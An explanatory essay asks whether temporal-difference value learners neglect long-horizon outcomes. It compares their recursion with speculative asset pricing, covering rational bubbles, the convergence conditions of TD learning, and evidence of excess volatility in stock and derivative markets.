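# Do speculative value learners systematically neglect long-horizon consequences?

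## What a speculative value learner is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. Many of its methods rely on an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. In a widely used way of learning that estimate, the program moves one step ahead and corrects its estimate for the previous situation toward its estimate for the new one, without waiting for the reward to arrive. Similarly, people who buy shares to resell them judge a share today by what they expect it to sell for next month, when the next buyer will judge it in much the same way.

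A *speculative value learner* is any learner or market that sets the value of a state from later valuations of what follows it. The label is purely descriptive. It is useful because economists have suspected since at least the 1930s that markets full of resellers price distant payoffs badly. If they are right, and speculation itself is the cause, learning algorithms with the same structure may neglect distant outcomes too. *Neglect* here means giving an outcome less weight than the learner's own objective and information justify.

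### Values in a small example

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses the example of a corridor of three squares, S1, S2 and S3, with an exit at each end. Each square is a *state*. From any square, the agent (the program that acts) can step up or down. Stepping down out of S3 earns a *reward* of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step earns 0. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. Suppose the policy is to keep stepping down.

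The *return* from a state is the total reward from there to the end, with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *value function* V gives the expected return from each state under the policy. With γ = 0.9, V(S3) is 1, V(S2) is 0.9 and V(S1) is 0.81.

Discounting is part of the objective, so the lower value at S1 is not neglect. A designer who sets γ at 0.9 has decided that a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a percent as much as the same reward now. One may object to that decision, but a learner that applies the discount correctly has made no error.

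### Learning from the outcome or from the next estimate

An agent that does not know these values can learn them by waiting. It walks to the exit, adds up the discounted reward it actually received, which is the *Monte Carlo return* G, and moves its estimate for each state it visited toward that figure:

V(s) ← V(s) + a[G − V(s)]

The step size a, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* keeps the form of this update and changes the target:

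V(s) ← V(s) + a[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward for the step just taken and s′ is the state it led to. The learner no longer needs to know how the episode ends, because its estimate V(s′) stands in for all later rewards. Using the learner's own current estimate as part of the target is called *bootstrapping*. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns economists that statisticians use the same word for an unrelated method of resampling data.

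If every estimate starts at zero and a = 1, the Monte Carlo learner has all three values right after one walk down from S1. The TD learner has only V(S3) right, at 1, because the estimates for S2 and S3 were still zero when it used them as targets. A second walk brings V(S2) to 0.9, and a third brings V(S1) to 0.81.

TD has an advantage over Monte Carlo learning when outcomes depend on chance. The corridor contains no chance events, so TD looks like the worse method there. A Monte Carlo return adds up many random rewards, so it varies a great deal between episodes. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave TD its first formal theory and explained its advantage with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In one game, a new position leads to the bad one, but the player happens to win. Monte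 Carlo learning credits the new position with a win. TD gives it the bad position's poor rating, which is more accurate because the lucky finish had nothing to do with the new position.

Sutton also describes how this can go wrong. Suppose the bad position always leads to a win when it follows the new position. The bad position's rating averages over all the routes to it, so TD passes a misleading value back to the new position.

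The two methods are the ends of a scale. A learner can build a target from n real rewards followed by the estimated value of the state it reaches after them. TD(λ) averages these targets over all n, with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, so that λ = 0 gives the one-step TD target and λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo return. Sutton compared seven settings of λ on a random walk over five squares, in which the learner predicted the chance of leaving on the right. He used 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learners went over the same data until their estimates settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest error and λ = 1 the largest. After a single pass, λ = 1 still gave the largest error, but the best setting was about 0.3, which Sutton attributed partly to information spreading backward slowly under λ = 0. Valuing a state by later valuations is therefore not a mistake in itself, and in this experiment it made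 better use of limited data.

### The same recursion in an asset market

An asset such as a share entitles its holder to a stream of payments, the dividends D(t+1), D(t+2) and so on. Its *fundamental value* is the expected discounted sum of all of them:

F(t) = E[δD(t+1) + δ²D(t+2) + …]

E stands for an expected value, and δ plays the same role as γ. The formula resembles the value function because, as Rawat points out, the return in reinforcement learning is close to what economists call present discounted value.

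Owners can also sell. Someone who plans to hold a share for one period will receive one dividend and then the resale price, and so should be willing to pay

P(t) = E[δ(D(t+1) + P(t+1))]

Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, derive this rule for a market in which groups of investors hold different beliefs. The price is the highest such expectation in any group, because the most optimistic group buys all the shares. They also prove that looking one period ahead is enough, because no plan to hold for longer can do better on average if prices satisfy the one-period rule.

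The pricing rule and the TD target match as follows.

| | TD learning | Asset market |
|---|---|---|
| Present valuation | V(s) | P(t) |
| Next payment | r | D(t+1) |
| Later valuation | V(s′) | P(t+1) |
| Discount factor | γ | δ |
| Whole target | r + γV(s′) | δ(D(t+1) + P(t+1)) |
| Value without speculation | expected return | fundamental value |

The discount δ multiplies the dividend, while γ does not multiply r, but only because the dividend is assumed to arrive at the end of the period and the reward at the start. The more important difference is that TD is a procedure that moves an estimate part of the way toward one sampled target, while the pricing rule is a condition that today's price must equal the expected target. The pricing rule therefore has nothing that corresponds to the step size. Its exact counterpart is the Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]. TD converges to the solution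 of this equation under the right conditions, including a good enough description of the state.

In the Bellman equation both V's belong to one learner, whereas in the pricing rule P(t+1) is what other people will pay, and other people may disagree. Harrison and Kreps work through a share that pays either 0 or 1 each period, with δ = 0.75 and two groups who hold different views about when dividends will come. After a period without a dividend, the first group would pay at most 1.33 to hold the share forever and the second at most 1.45, but the market price is 24/13, or about 1.85. After a dividend the figures are 1.22 and 1.91, and the price is 27/13, or about 2.08 (the article prints 2.04, apparently a slip). Each group pays more than it thinks the dividends are worth because it expects to sell to the other group when the other is more optimistic. Harrison and Kreps define speculation as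 this willingness to pay extra for the right to resell. Their result depends on a ban on short selling, which stops pessimists from selling shares they do not own.

In their model, investors at least correctly foresee the price in every circumstance. Adam and Marcet (2011), in *Internal rationality, imperfect market knowledge and asset prices*, drop that assumption. Their investors plan sensibly but do not know how the market forms its prices, so the share price depends on what they expect the next price and dividend to be. It equals the discounted sum of dividends only if we assume investors know a great deal about the market.

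### Collectors and investors

If every buyer buys in order to resell, something has to tie prices to what the asset pays. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes two kinds of trader. *Collectors* buy a thing because they think it has worth in itself, and are content to keep it. *Investors* buy it because they expect someone to pay more later. Most real traders fall between the two. Demski had in mind reasoning systems built from trading sub-agents, but the idea is easiest to see in an ordinary betting market, where a judge pays one dollar for every winning ticket after the event. The judge can be treated as a trader with unlimited money who buys winning tickets and never resells them, which makes the judge a pure collector. Everyone who traded earlier was at least partly an investor, guessing what later traders and finally the judge would pay.

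The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He used "enterprise" for forecasting what an asset will yield over its whole life and "speculation" for forecasting the psychology of the market. He thought speculation was sensible for the individual. Someone who believes that an investment is worth 30, but that the market will price it at 20 in three months, should not pay 25 for it today.

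The algebra shows why there must be a collector somewhere. Apply the pricing rule to its own right-hand side n times and it becomes

P(t) = E[δD(t+1) + … + δⁿD(t+n)] + δⁿE[P(t+n)]

The dividends determine the price only if the last term shrinks to zero as n grows, which the rule alone does not guarantee. Harrison and Kreps point out that if a price satisfies the rule, it still does after adding a bubble of size cδ⁻ᵗ, for any positive c. The bubble grows just fast enough to compensate each buyer for waiting. A known final date rules out such a bubble, because nobody will pay for a share with no dividends left and no later buyer.

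In TD learning, the environment has the collector's role. Rewards come from outside the value function, and the end of an episode has a value of zero by definition. With γ = 1 and no end, one could add any constant to every value and the Bellman equation would still hold. *Exploiting Distributional Value Functions for Financial Market Valuation* (2024) gives the standard safeguard, which is that the equation has a single solution if γ is below 1 or the process is sure to end. The market bubble can persist with δ below 1 only because it grows without limit, and the values in a fixed table for a finite set of states cannot do that. Ordinary TD learners therefore have an anchor that share markets may lack. But that anchor may be thousands of steps from the state being valued, and having it does not guarantee that they learn the state's value well.

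### Underweighting, noise and lost contact

"Getting the long run wrong" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The corridor helps distinguish them. The correct value of S1 is 0.81.

*Underweighting* is a consistent error in one direction. If a learner behaves as if γ were 0.8 when its objective uses 0.9, its estimate for S1 settles at 0.64. Averaging over many such learners will not help, because all their estimates are too low. Only this error is neglect in the strict sense. It can also be temporary, as when the TD learner above gave S1 a value of zero for two walks and then corrected its estimate.

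*Noisy estimation* does not consistently push estimates up or down. One training run produces an estimate of 0.50 for S1 and another produces 1.12. The estimates are right on average, but any single learner may act badly on its own estimate. Noise that grows with distance would make a learner unreliable about the far future without making it short-sighted.

*Lost contact* means that the estimate has stopped depending on the outcome. For example, the estimate for S1 might stay the same when the reward at the exit rises from 1 to 2, or drift while the reward stays fixed. The estimate may end up too high or too low. Adam, Beutel and Marcet (2014), in *Stock Price Booms and Expected Capital Gains*, describe a market version, in which investors' beliefs about price gains can temporarily decouple share prices from fundamental value. In surveys, investors were too optimistic at market peaks and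 too pessimistic at troughs. Such a market overprices the future in some years and underprices it in others.

These errors need different tests. Prices that swing more than later dividends can justify may indicate noise or lost contact, but the swings alone do not show that the average price is too low. Evidence of underweighting would be that distant payoffs are underpriced on average, after allowing for their risk.

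### The argument under test

The case for expecting neglect from speculative value learners rests on four premises.

1. These learners set the value of a state from later valuations.
2. Asset markets do the same.
3. Asset markets misprice distant payoffs.
4. The cause of that mispricing is also present in the learners.

Premise 1 is true by construction of any TD method with λ below 1, but it applies less as λ rises. Premise 2 is more true of some markets than others. Keynes denied that speculation always outweighs enterprise, though he thought its influence in New York was enormous. Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and it must specify a direction before it can support a conclusion about neglect, because speculation can move prices either way. Keynes's buyer refuses to pay 25 for something worth 30, which pulls the price down. The investors in Harrison and Kreps's model push the price above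 what any of them thinks the dividends are worth.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Two systems can obey the same recursion while only one of them makes mistakes, since the recursion is compatible with correct values. Several of the causes that economists propose for market errors also have no obvious place in a single learning algorithm. The premium in Harrison and Kreps's example comes from disagreement among investors, and with only one group of investors, the lowest price that fits their rule is the expected discounted dividends. Keynes blamed, among other things, the human wish for quick results, the danger of borrowing to hold a position through a period of losses, and the harsh treatment that investment committees give to anyone who fails unconventionally.

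The most promising candidate for a shared cause is learning from one's own valuations. Adam, Marcet and Nicolini (2016), in *Stock Market Volatility and Learning*, model investors who forecast price growth from past price growth. When their forecasts rise, they bid more, and the resulting price increase appears to confirm the forecast. In earlier models, investors learned only about dividends and income, which their beliefs could not affect, and learning generally added little volatility. A TD learner's target also includes its own estimates, so an error at S2 will spread to S1. But the parallel is incomplete, because a higher forecast in the market raises the price, which is part of what the investor earns, while the agent in the corridor collects 1 on leaving S3 whatever it believed beforehand. The two cases are more alike when the value function also guides the policy, because the estimates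 then influence which rewards the agent meets. Market data can suggest mechanisms of this kind, but only experiments on the algorithms can establish whether those mechanisms operate there and whether they produce neglect.

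## When a value learned from later valuations is correct

In the corridor, the TD learner never looked more than one square ahead, yet after three walks it had the right value for S1. More generally, a single consistent forecaster who looks only one step ahead can recover the full long-run value, so valuing things by their later valuations does not by itself make a learner short-sighted.

### How one-step forecasts add up

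Let V(t) be the value that a forecaster gives to its situation at time t, and r(t) the reward for the step it is about to take. Eₜ stands for an expectation that uses everything the forecaster knows at time t. The one-step rule is

V(t) = Eₜ[r(t) + γV(t+1)]

At time t+1 the same forecaster will apply the same rule:

V(t+1) = Eₜ₊₁[r(t+1) + γV(t+2)]

Substituting this for V(t+1) gives

V(t) = Eₜ[r(t) + γEₜ₊₁[r(t+1) + γV(t+2)]]

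The right-hand side now contains a forecast of a forecast. The *law of iterated expectations* removes it, because for any quantity X, Eₜ[Eₜ₊₁[X]] = Eₜ[X]. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. Before the first toss it is worth 1/4. After that toss it will be worth either 1/2 or 0, with equal chances, and the average of those is 1/4 again. So the inner expectation drops out:

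V(t) = Eₜ[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²V(t+2)]

Repeating the substitution n times in all gives

V(t) = Eₜ[r(t) + γr(t+1) + … + γⁿ⁻¹r(t+n−1)] + γⁿEₜ[V(t+n)]

If γ is below 1 and the values stay within fixed limits, the last term shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving the expected return. A reward 1,000 steps away enters that return with weight γ¹⁰⁰⁰, the same weight the objective gives it.

Holding periods are therefore poor evidence of whether prices reflect distant dividends. A trader who sells every share within a month may still pay a price that fully reflects dividends thirty years away, provided next month's buyer also pays such a price.

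The one-step rule also corrects wrong starting values. If a forecaster applies it to every state at once, using the true probabilities, each application reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) restate this standard result in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* Repeated application therefore leads to the Bellman equation's single solution, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes. Rawat calculates that cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

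The argument depends on five conditions: the same beliefs throughout, the right discount factor, a correct final valuation, a representation that can express the correct values, and enough updates to reach them. Any of these conditions can fail, but not every failure leads the learner to neglect long-horizon consequences.

### One set of beliefs

The law of iterated expectations holds when the later forecaster uses the same probabilities as the earlier one and has forgotten nothing. If the later valuation comes from someone with different beliefs, the law does not apply at that step.

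A ticket pays 1 if a coin lands heads next year, and there is no discounting. Its owner puts the chance at 0.5 but knows that next month's buyers will put it at 0.9. The ticket is worth 0.9 to her today because she can sell it to them, so her own estimate does not affect the price. If next month's buyers will put the chance at 0.1 and she has to sell to them, the ticket is worth 0.1. Disagreement therefore raises the price when owners are free to sell or keep, as in Harrison and Kreps's model, and can lower it when they are forced to sell.

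The Chicago Fed's *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a review of bubble theory, argues that models should be divided mainly by whether traders share the same beliefs, because rational traders who start from different beliefs can produce much the same overpricing as irrational ones. Economists usually divide the models by whether all traders are rational. When many traders have private information, the law of iterated expectations can fail for the market's average forecast even if each trader reasons correctly.

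A TD learner with a single value function nearly meets this condition automatically. The small exception is that many learners take their targets from an older copy of the value function, which they refresh only after a set number of steps. The two valuations differ for a while, but the copy catches up, so this causes a delay, not a lasting disagreement.

### The right discount factor

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37, and one 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.00004. These weights follow from the choice of γ, so a learner that applies them is not neglecting distant rewards.

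The same γ can make an agent seem far-sighted or short-sighted, depending on how rewards are spread over time. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 1 at every step forever has a total value of 100, and about 37 of that comes from rewards at least 100 steps away. But a single reward at step 1,000 would have to exceed 20,000 to count as much as a reward of 1 now.

An error arises when the learner uses a different γ from the one in its objective, such as 0.99 instead of 0.999.

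| Steps until the reward | Weight under the objective | Weight the learner gives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |

An error in γ of less than 1% per step is harmless at ten steps, but at a thousand it makes the learner give the reward about 1/8,500 of the weight it should. This is neglect in the strict sense. But it is caused by the wrong γ and not by bootstrapping, since a Monte Carlo learner with the same γ would also discount the actual rewards too steeply.

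In practice it may be unclear which objective a learner should be judged by. Rawat lowered the monthly discount factor from 0.9999 in the original economic model to 0.95 for a simulation of bus-engine replacement, partly because neural networks trained more stably. This cut the effective horizon from roughly 10,000 months to 20. The trained learner is nearly optimal under the 0.95 objective, but judged by the original one, the deliberately lowered discount factor makes it neglect almost everything beyond the first few years.

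### An anchor at the end

The derivation also assumed that the last term, γⁿEₜ[V(t+n)], shrinks to zero as n grows. If it doesn't, a price can be wrong at every date even though it always satisfies the one-step rule.

Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, gives a simple case. A share pays a dividend of 1 every period and the discount factor is 1/2, so its fundamental value is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The one-step rule is

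P(t) = ½(1 + P(t+1))

A constant price of 1 satisfies it. So does the sequence 2, 3, 5, 9, 17, since ½(1 + 3) = 2, ½(1 + 5) = 3, and so on. Any price of the form 1 + a·2ᵗ works. The term a·2ᵗ is a bubble of the kind Harrison and Kreps described, which economists call a *rational bubble*. Every buyer knows the share is overpriced but expects the next buyer to overpay by twice as much.

With the same numbers, a known final date rules out the bubble. Suppose everyone knows that the fourth trade will be the last. Whoever buys then must keep the share, and will pay 1 instead of 9 for its remaining dividends. The buyer at the third trade can foresee this and will pay only ½(1 + 1) = 1. The same reasoning applies to the second trade and then the first.

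Without a final date the bubble is harder to exclude, and Tirole's argument depends on the number of traders. Suppose A owns the share and sells it to B for 2, buys it back for 3, sells it again for 5, and so on. A can secure a gain of 2 by making the first sale and leaving the market for good. B can secure 0, after discounting, by buying at 2, collecting one dividend, selling at 3 and leaving. These gains total 2, but all the dividends together are worth only 1. The two plans cannot both succeed, because each requires the other trader to stay. Tirole proves that no bubble survives with a finite number of traders who start from the same beliefs and plan over the whole future, even if they have different private information.

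He calls the one-step version of equilibrium "myopic" and concludes that bubbles depend on the myopia of traders. This does not support the charge of neglect, because the myopic buyers in his example pay too much for the share. Buyers who neglected its later dividends would pay too little. A rational bubble can overprice an asset but cannot underprice it, because a lasting negative bubble would eventually push the price below zero. With a = −0.1 the price would fall to −0.6 by date 4, and nobody has to pay to get rid of a share that yields dividends.

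Such bubbles can exist in theory if new buyers keep arriving forever. According to the Chicago Fed review, the economy must then grow at least as fast as the interest rate, so that each generation can afford the larger price, and something must limit the supply of the asset. The review also describes a test by Giglio and colleagues on housing in Britain and Singapore, where some homes are sold on leases of hundreds of years. A lease has a final date, so it cannot carry a rational bubble, while a home owned outright could. Rents several centuries away are worth almost nothing today, so without a bubble the two kinds of home should cost the same. They did, even during the price boom of the mid-2000s. This is good evidence against rational bubbles in those markets, but buyers may still have overpaid for some other reason, such as differing beliefs.

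A learning algorithm can have a similar problem when its data are incomplete. Fujimoto and colleagues consider two states, which I will call X and Y, where every reward is zero.

The data contain a single step, from X to Y, and nothing about what happens after Y. The correct value of both states is 0, but the Bellman equation also holds on the data if X has the value C and Y has the value C/γ, for any C. As in the bubble, the value grows by a factor of 1/γ per step and is consistent with every observed reward. Here, however, C can be negative, so this failure is not biased toward overestimation or underestimation.

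The problem disappears when the data cover every state that the policy can reach, because only the correct values then satisfy the equation. Rawat also gives a condition for infinite state spaces: only one solution has values that grow, on average, by a factor of less than 1/γ per step. A bubble grows by exactly 1/γ per step, so the condition excludes it.

### A representation that can hold the correct values

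So far each state has had its own entry in a table. That is impossible for large problems (the game of Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ states), so learners usually compute values from features of the state. In the simplest case the value is a weighted sum of features, and learning adjusts the weights. The correct values may not be expressible in this form. The learner can then do no better than the closest expressible value function, whose distance from the correct one is the *best achievable error*. This distance is usually a root-mean-square error that weights each state by how often the agent visits it.

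Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD(λ) with a weighted sum of features converges, and they limited how far from the truth it can end up:

error of TD(λ) ≤ [(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)] × best achievable error

If the features can express the correct values, the best achievable error is zero and TD finds those values for any λ. Otherwise, the error bound also depends on the factor multiplying the best achievable error. *Rate of Convergence and Error Bounds for LSTD(λ)* (Tagorti and Scherrer, 2014) also gives a sharper version, with √[(1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2λγ)] in place of 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 the two factors are as follows.

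| λ | Original factor | Sharper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.95 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The dependence on λ reflects a real weakness of bootstrapping, which is that errors spread from one estimate to the next. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the error in a state's value is exactly 1/(1 − γ) times a weighted average of the one-step errors in the states ahead. At γ = 0.99, if every value is 100 too high, each one-step error is only 1, so a learner's estimates can be almost consistent with each other and still be far from correct.

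Still, the table shows worst cases. One-step errors with mixed signs largely cancel, and only errors that tend in the same direction accumulate. The bound also limits the error's size but not its sign. To show neglect, one would need a separate reason to expect the errors to reduce the weight on distant rewards.

The bound barely constrains the direction of the error, as a chain of 100 states shows. The agent walks from one end to the other and earns 1 on leaving the last state, with γ = 0.99. The correct value is 0.37 at the first state and rises to 1 at the last. If the learner's representation is so crude that all 100 states share one value, Monte Carlo learning settles at the average of the correct values, 0.63. TD(0) settles at 0.50, because 99 of its 100 targets are 0.99 times the shared value. TD(0) therefore gives the reward too little weight in states close to it and too much in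 the most distant ones. At the first state, it is more accurate than Monte Carlo. Its overall error is about 1.2 times the best achievable, far below either limit.

The guarantee requires the learner to draw its states from the actual course of the process, in the proportions in which they occur. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that TD can diverge, meaning that its estimates never settle, if it samples states in other proportions. They also construct a nonlinear representation with which it diverges, though they call the example somewhat contrived and leave open whether neural networks behave that way. Diverging estimates can become far too high or far too low, and researchers have had to use experiments to measure how errors grow in neural networks.

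Setting λ to 1 would avoid the amplification, but it can increase the error when data are scarce. Tagorti and Scherrer add a second term to the bound for the error from a limited sample, and this term grows with λ. They tested the trade-off on 1,000 random problems with 100 states, 20 random features and γ = 0.99. The best λ rose steadily with the amount of data and approached 1 only when there was a great deal of it.

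### Enough updates

Failure of the remaining condition most resembles neglect. For example, a learner might start with values of zero and use a step size of 0.5 on a chain of ten states, with no discounting and a reward of 1 for leaving the last state. The correct value of every state is 1.

After one walk, Monte Carlo learning has raised the value of every state to 0.5, while TD(0) has raised only the last state's value, as it did in the corridor. Under TD(0), the ninth state's value rises to 0.25 on the second walk, and the eighth's rises to 0.125 on the third. The reward's effect moves back one state per walk and halves each time, so it reaches the first state on the tenth walk.

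| Walks completed | First state, TD(0) | First state, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 19 | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 40 | above 0.999 | almost 1 |

After ten walks the learner has seen the same reward ten times, but its estimate for the first state barely reflects it. The learner underweights the reward whatever the starting values are. If every state had started at 2, the estimate for the first state would be 1.999 after ten walks. That is too high instead of too low, but the weight on the actual outcome would still be 0.001.

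Rawat ran a similar test on a 20-state corridor with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.05. The learner's average error fell below 0.05 after 52 episodes with λ = 1 and after 141 with λ = 0.8. With λ = 0, the error was still 0.40 when the experiment ended after 200 episodes. Both chains and the corridor are deterministic, so they overstate TD's disadvantage in noisier problems, but the delay is real and grows with distance.

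The delay disappears with enough practice. Rawat gives the standard guarantee for Q-learning, a form of TD that learns the values of actions. The estimates converge to the correct values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and its step sizes shrink slowly enough that learning never stalls but fast enough that the noise dies out. A finite training run may stop well before the estimates converge.

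The guarantee also assumes that the environment does not change. If the reward at the end of the ten-state chain keeps changing, the TD estimate for the first state becomes an average of past rewards that are, on average, 19 walks old, compared with one walk old for the last state. The first state's estimate still gives the reward its full weight in the long run, but it is always out of date. The learner therefore undervalues the distant outcome while rewards are rising and overvalues it while they are falling.

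## Excess volatility: do prices move too much for the payoffs that follow?

A market of resellers can price shares correctly if each buyer forecasts the next price well. Economists can check how well buyers have done by comparing old share prices with the dividends that followed. Their best-known test is whether prices move more than later payoffs can justify, a pattern called *excess volatility*.

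### A limit on how much a good forecast can vary

Let p be today's price and p* the discounted sum of the dividends that companies actually go on to pay. Nobody knows p* today, so the price can only be a forecast of it, with some error u:

p* = p + u

If p is the best possible forecast, u is uncorrelated with p. Otherwise investors could do better. For example, if disappointing dividends tended to follow high prices, they could improve the forecast by marking high prices down. The variances of uncorrelated quantities add up, so

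var(p*) = var(p) + var(u)

Since var(u) cannot be negative, the price cannot vary more than p* does. Shiller (1981) used this *variance bound* to test the stock market in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes*.

The ticket that pays 1 if two coin tosses both land heads obeys the bound. After the first toss it is worth 0.5 or 0, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.25. The final payoff is 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The payoff varies more because it also depends on the second toss, which nobody can forecast.

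### A century of share prices

Shiller used the Standard and Poor's index from 1871 to 1979 and a second data set that followed the 30 companies of the 1928 Dow Jones index through 1979. He adjusted prices and dividends for inflation and divided them by their long-run growth trend. He then calculated p* by working backward through the recorded dividends, using the average detrended price as his guess at the value of all dividends after 1979. This guess strongly affects p* for the last few years but has a weight of under 1% in the figure for 1871.

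| | Standard and Poor's | Dow Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the price, p | 50.1 | 355.9 |
| Standard deviation of p* | 9.0 | 26.8 |
| Ratio | 5.6 | 13.3 |

Under the bound, the ratio should be at most 1. Shiller also derived a limit on the yearly change in price, given how much dividends vary, and prices exceeded that limit by factors of 5.3 and 7.4. He therefore described prices as five to thirteen times too volatile.

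The violation is so large because p* averages dividends over decades, so a few bad years hardly affect it. Even in the Great Depression, dividends on the Standard and Poor's index were well below trend in only four years, by 10 to 25%. Shiller concluded that later dividends could not justify the crash of 1929–32. He calculated that a reasonable fear of a disaster that never came could explain it only if that disaster would have been many times worse than the Depression.

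Stephen LeRoy and Richard Porter independently reached a similar conclusion in 1981, using company earnings after the Second World War, though the violations they found were less decisive. In a 1995 survey, *Volatility*, LeRoy and Steigerwald say that these violations were of borderline statistical significance, and that a faulty correction for trend made even that doubtful. More recently, Anghel and Caraiani, in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, replicated Shiller's result, extended it to 1963–2018, and found that the excess was still large but had shrunk.

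### Dividends that do not return to a trend

Shiller measured how far dividends strayed from a steady growth path. In *Dividend Variability and Variance Bounds Tests for the Rationality of Stock Market*, Marsh and Merton (1986) objected that dividends may have no such path to return to.

Suppose every change in dividends is permanent. The current dividend is then the best forecast of all later ones, so a 10% cut justifies an immediate 10% fall in the price. p* changes slowly because it averages what companies pay over the following decades. A century of data would show a jagged p and a smooth p*, much like Shiller's graphs, even though investors had made no mistakes.

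Kleidon (1986), in *Variance Bounds Tests and Stock Price Valuation Models*, argued that the test was also biased in small samples. A single historical sample tends to understate the variance of p*, partly because the guess about the final value fixes the end of the series. The sample can therefore violate the bound even when the market does not.

Shiller replied in 1988. LeRoy and Steigerwald report that he accepted that his estimate was biased under Kleidon's assumptions, but that his simulations indicated the violation in the real data was still too large for an efficient market to produce. Other economists developed better corrections for trend.

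LeRoy and Steigerwald nevertheless consider the simple bound almost untestable, because the expected gap between var(p*) and var(p) depends on how much investors know about future dividends. If they know a great deal, p varies nearly as much as p*, and sampling error can easily reverse the order. If they know little, p should hardly move, and even a small violation would be surprising. The theory does not specify what investors know, so it sets no threshold for how large a violation must be to reject it.

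They find the evidence from returns more convincing. Over periods of three to five years, average past returns predicted about 35% of the variation in the next period's returns, with low returns following high ones. Prices that overshoot and then come back would produce this pattern, although some economists argued that it largely disappears without the 1930s. The trend objection makes Shiller's factor of five to thirteen a poor guide to the size of the excess, but it does not explain why returns are predictable.

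### Discount rates that change over time

So far the discount rate has been constant. If investors demand a higher return in a recession, share prices will fall even if expected dividends do not. Shiller recognised that nobody could test his model if discount rates could vary without limit, so he worked out how much they would have to vary to explain the movements in prices. For the Standard and Poor's data, the discount rate's standard deviation had to be at least 4.4 percentage points. That implies a normal range of about −4% to 13.5% a year after inflation, which he thought implausibly wide.

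Thirty years later, Cochrane (2011), in *Presidential Address*, accepted variation of about that size. In his regressions on American shares since 1947, expected yearly returns had a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. He also used an approximate identity that Campbell and Shiller published in 1988. If a share's price is high relative to its dividend, then dividends must grow quickly, returns must be low, or the price must stay high relative to dividends. The fractions of the variation in price-dividend ratios attributed to these three outcomes must therefore add up to about one.

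Over 15-year horizons, Cochrane attributed 1.01 of the variation in the price-dividend ratio to low returns, 0.11 to dividend growth and −0.11 to the ratio staying high. He concluded that essentially all movement in the ratio reflects changes in expected returns. The −0.11 estimate is also evidence against the ever-growing rational bubbles discussed in the previous section. Cochrane gave no standard errors for these estimates, and there have been few 15-year periods since 1947.

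But the regressions don't show why returns were low after prices were high. Investors may have been willing to accept a low return, or they may have expected rapid dividend growth that did not happen and been disappointed. Both explanations fit the same prices and dividends, so choosing between them takes other evidence. Economists have found some by comparing the prices of payoffs due at different dates and by asking investors what they expect.

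### Comparing claims on the same cash flow

Giglio and Kelly (2016), in *Excess Volatility*, compared contracts that pay out on the same thing at different dates, so they did not need to know the right discount rate or the right forecast of payoffs. Their main example is the variance swap, whose payoff depends on how much the S&P 500 index fluctuates before the contract expires.

Let x be the amount by which this month's market variance exceeds its average. Turbulence usually fades, so suppose that prices treat a fraction ρ of any excess as surviving each month. Measured from their averages, the prices of claims on the variance 1, 2 and N months ahead are then

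f₁ = ρx, f₂ = ρ²x, …, f_N = ρᴺx

We can infer ρ from the two shortest claims. If the one-month claim rises by 1 and the two-month claim by 0.8, then ρ is 0.8, and the twelve-month claim should rise by 0.8¹¹, or 0.086. If it rises by 0.172 instead, it moves twice as much as it should, and the *variance ratio*, which is the actual variance divided by the variance implied by the short claims, is 2², or 4.

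One source of variation is too few for most real markets, so Giglio and Kelly generally used as many as they needed to explain 99% of price movements, which was between two and four. The same one-step rule applies: each price must equal the expected price of the same claim next month, when it will have one month less to run. The powers of ρ follow from this rule by the law of iterated expectations.

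Changes in discount rates do not invalidate the comparison as long as they fit the linear model, because ρ is estimated from market prices, not from the history of the payoffs. If investors demand more compensation for risk during a crisis, that affects the prices of the short claims too, so the estimate of ρ already reflects it.

| Market | Longest maturity | Variance ratio at that maturity |
|---|---|---|
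| S&P 500 variance swaps | 24 months | 2.2 |
| Options on Apple, Citigroup and IBM shares | 18 months | 2.3 to 3.5 |
| Options on five stock indices | 18 to 30 months | 1.1 to 4.8 |
| Options on three currency pairs | 24 months | 2.8 to 3.7 |
| Default insurance on three American banks | 15 years | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| Default insurance on Italy, Russia and Brazil | 30 years | 6.2 to 17.6 |
| Inflation swaps | 30 years | 6.1 |
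| Gold and oil futures | about 2 years | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| US Treasury bonds | 15 years | 1.2 |

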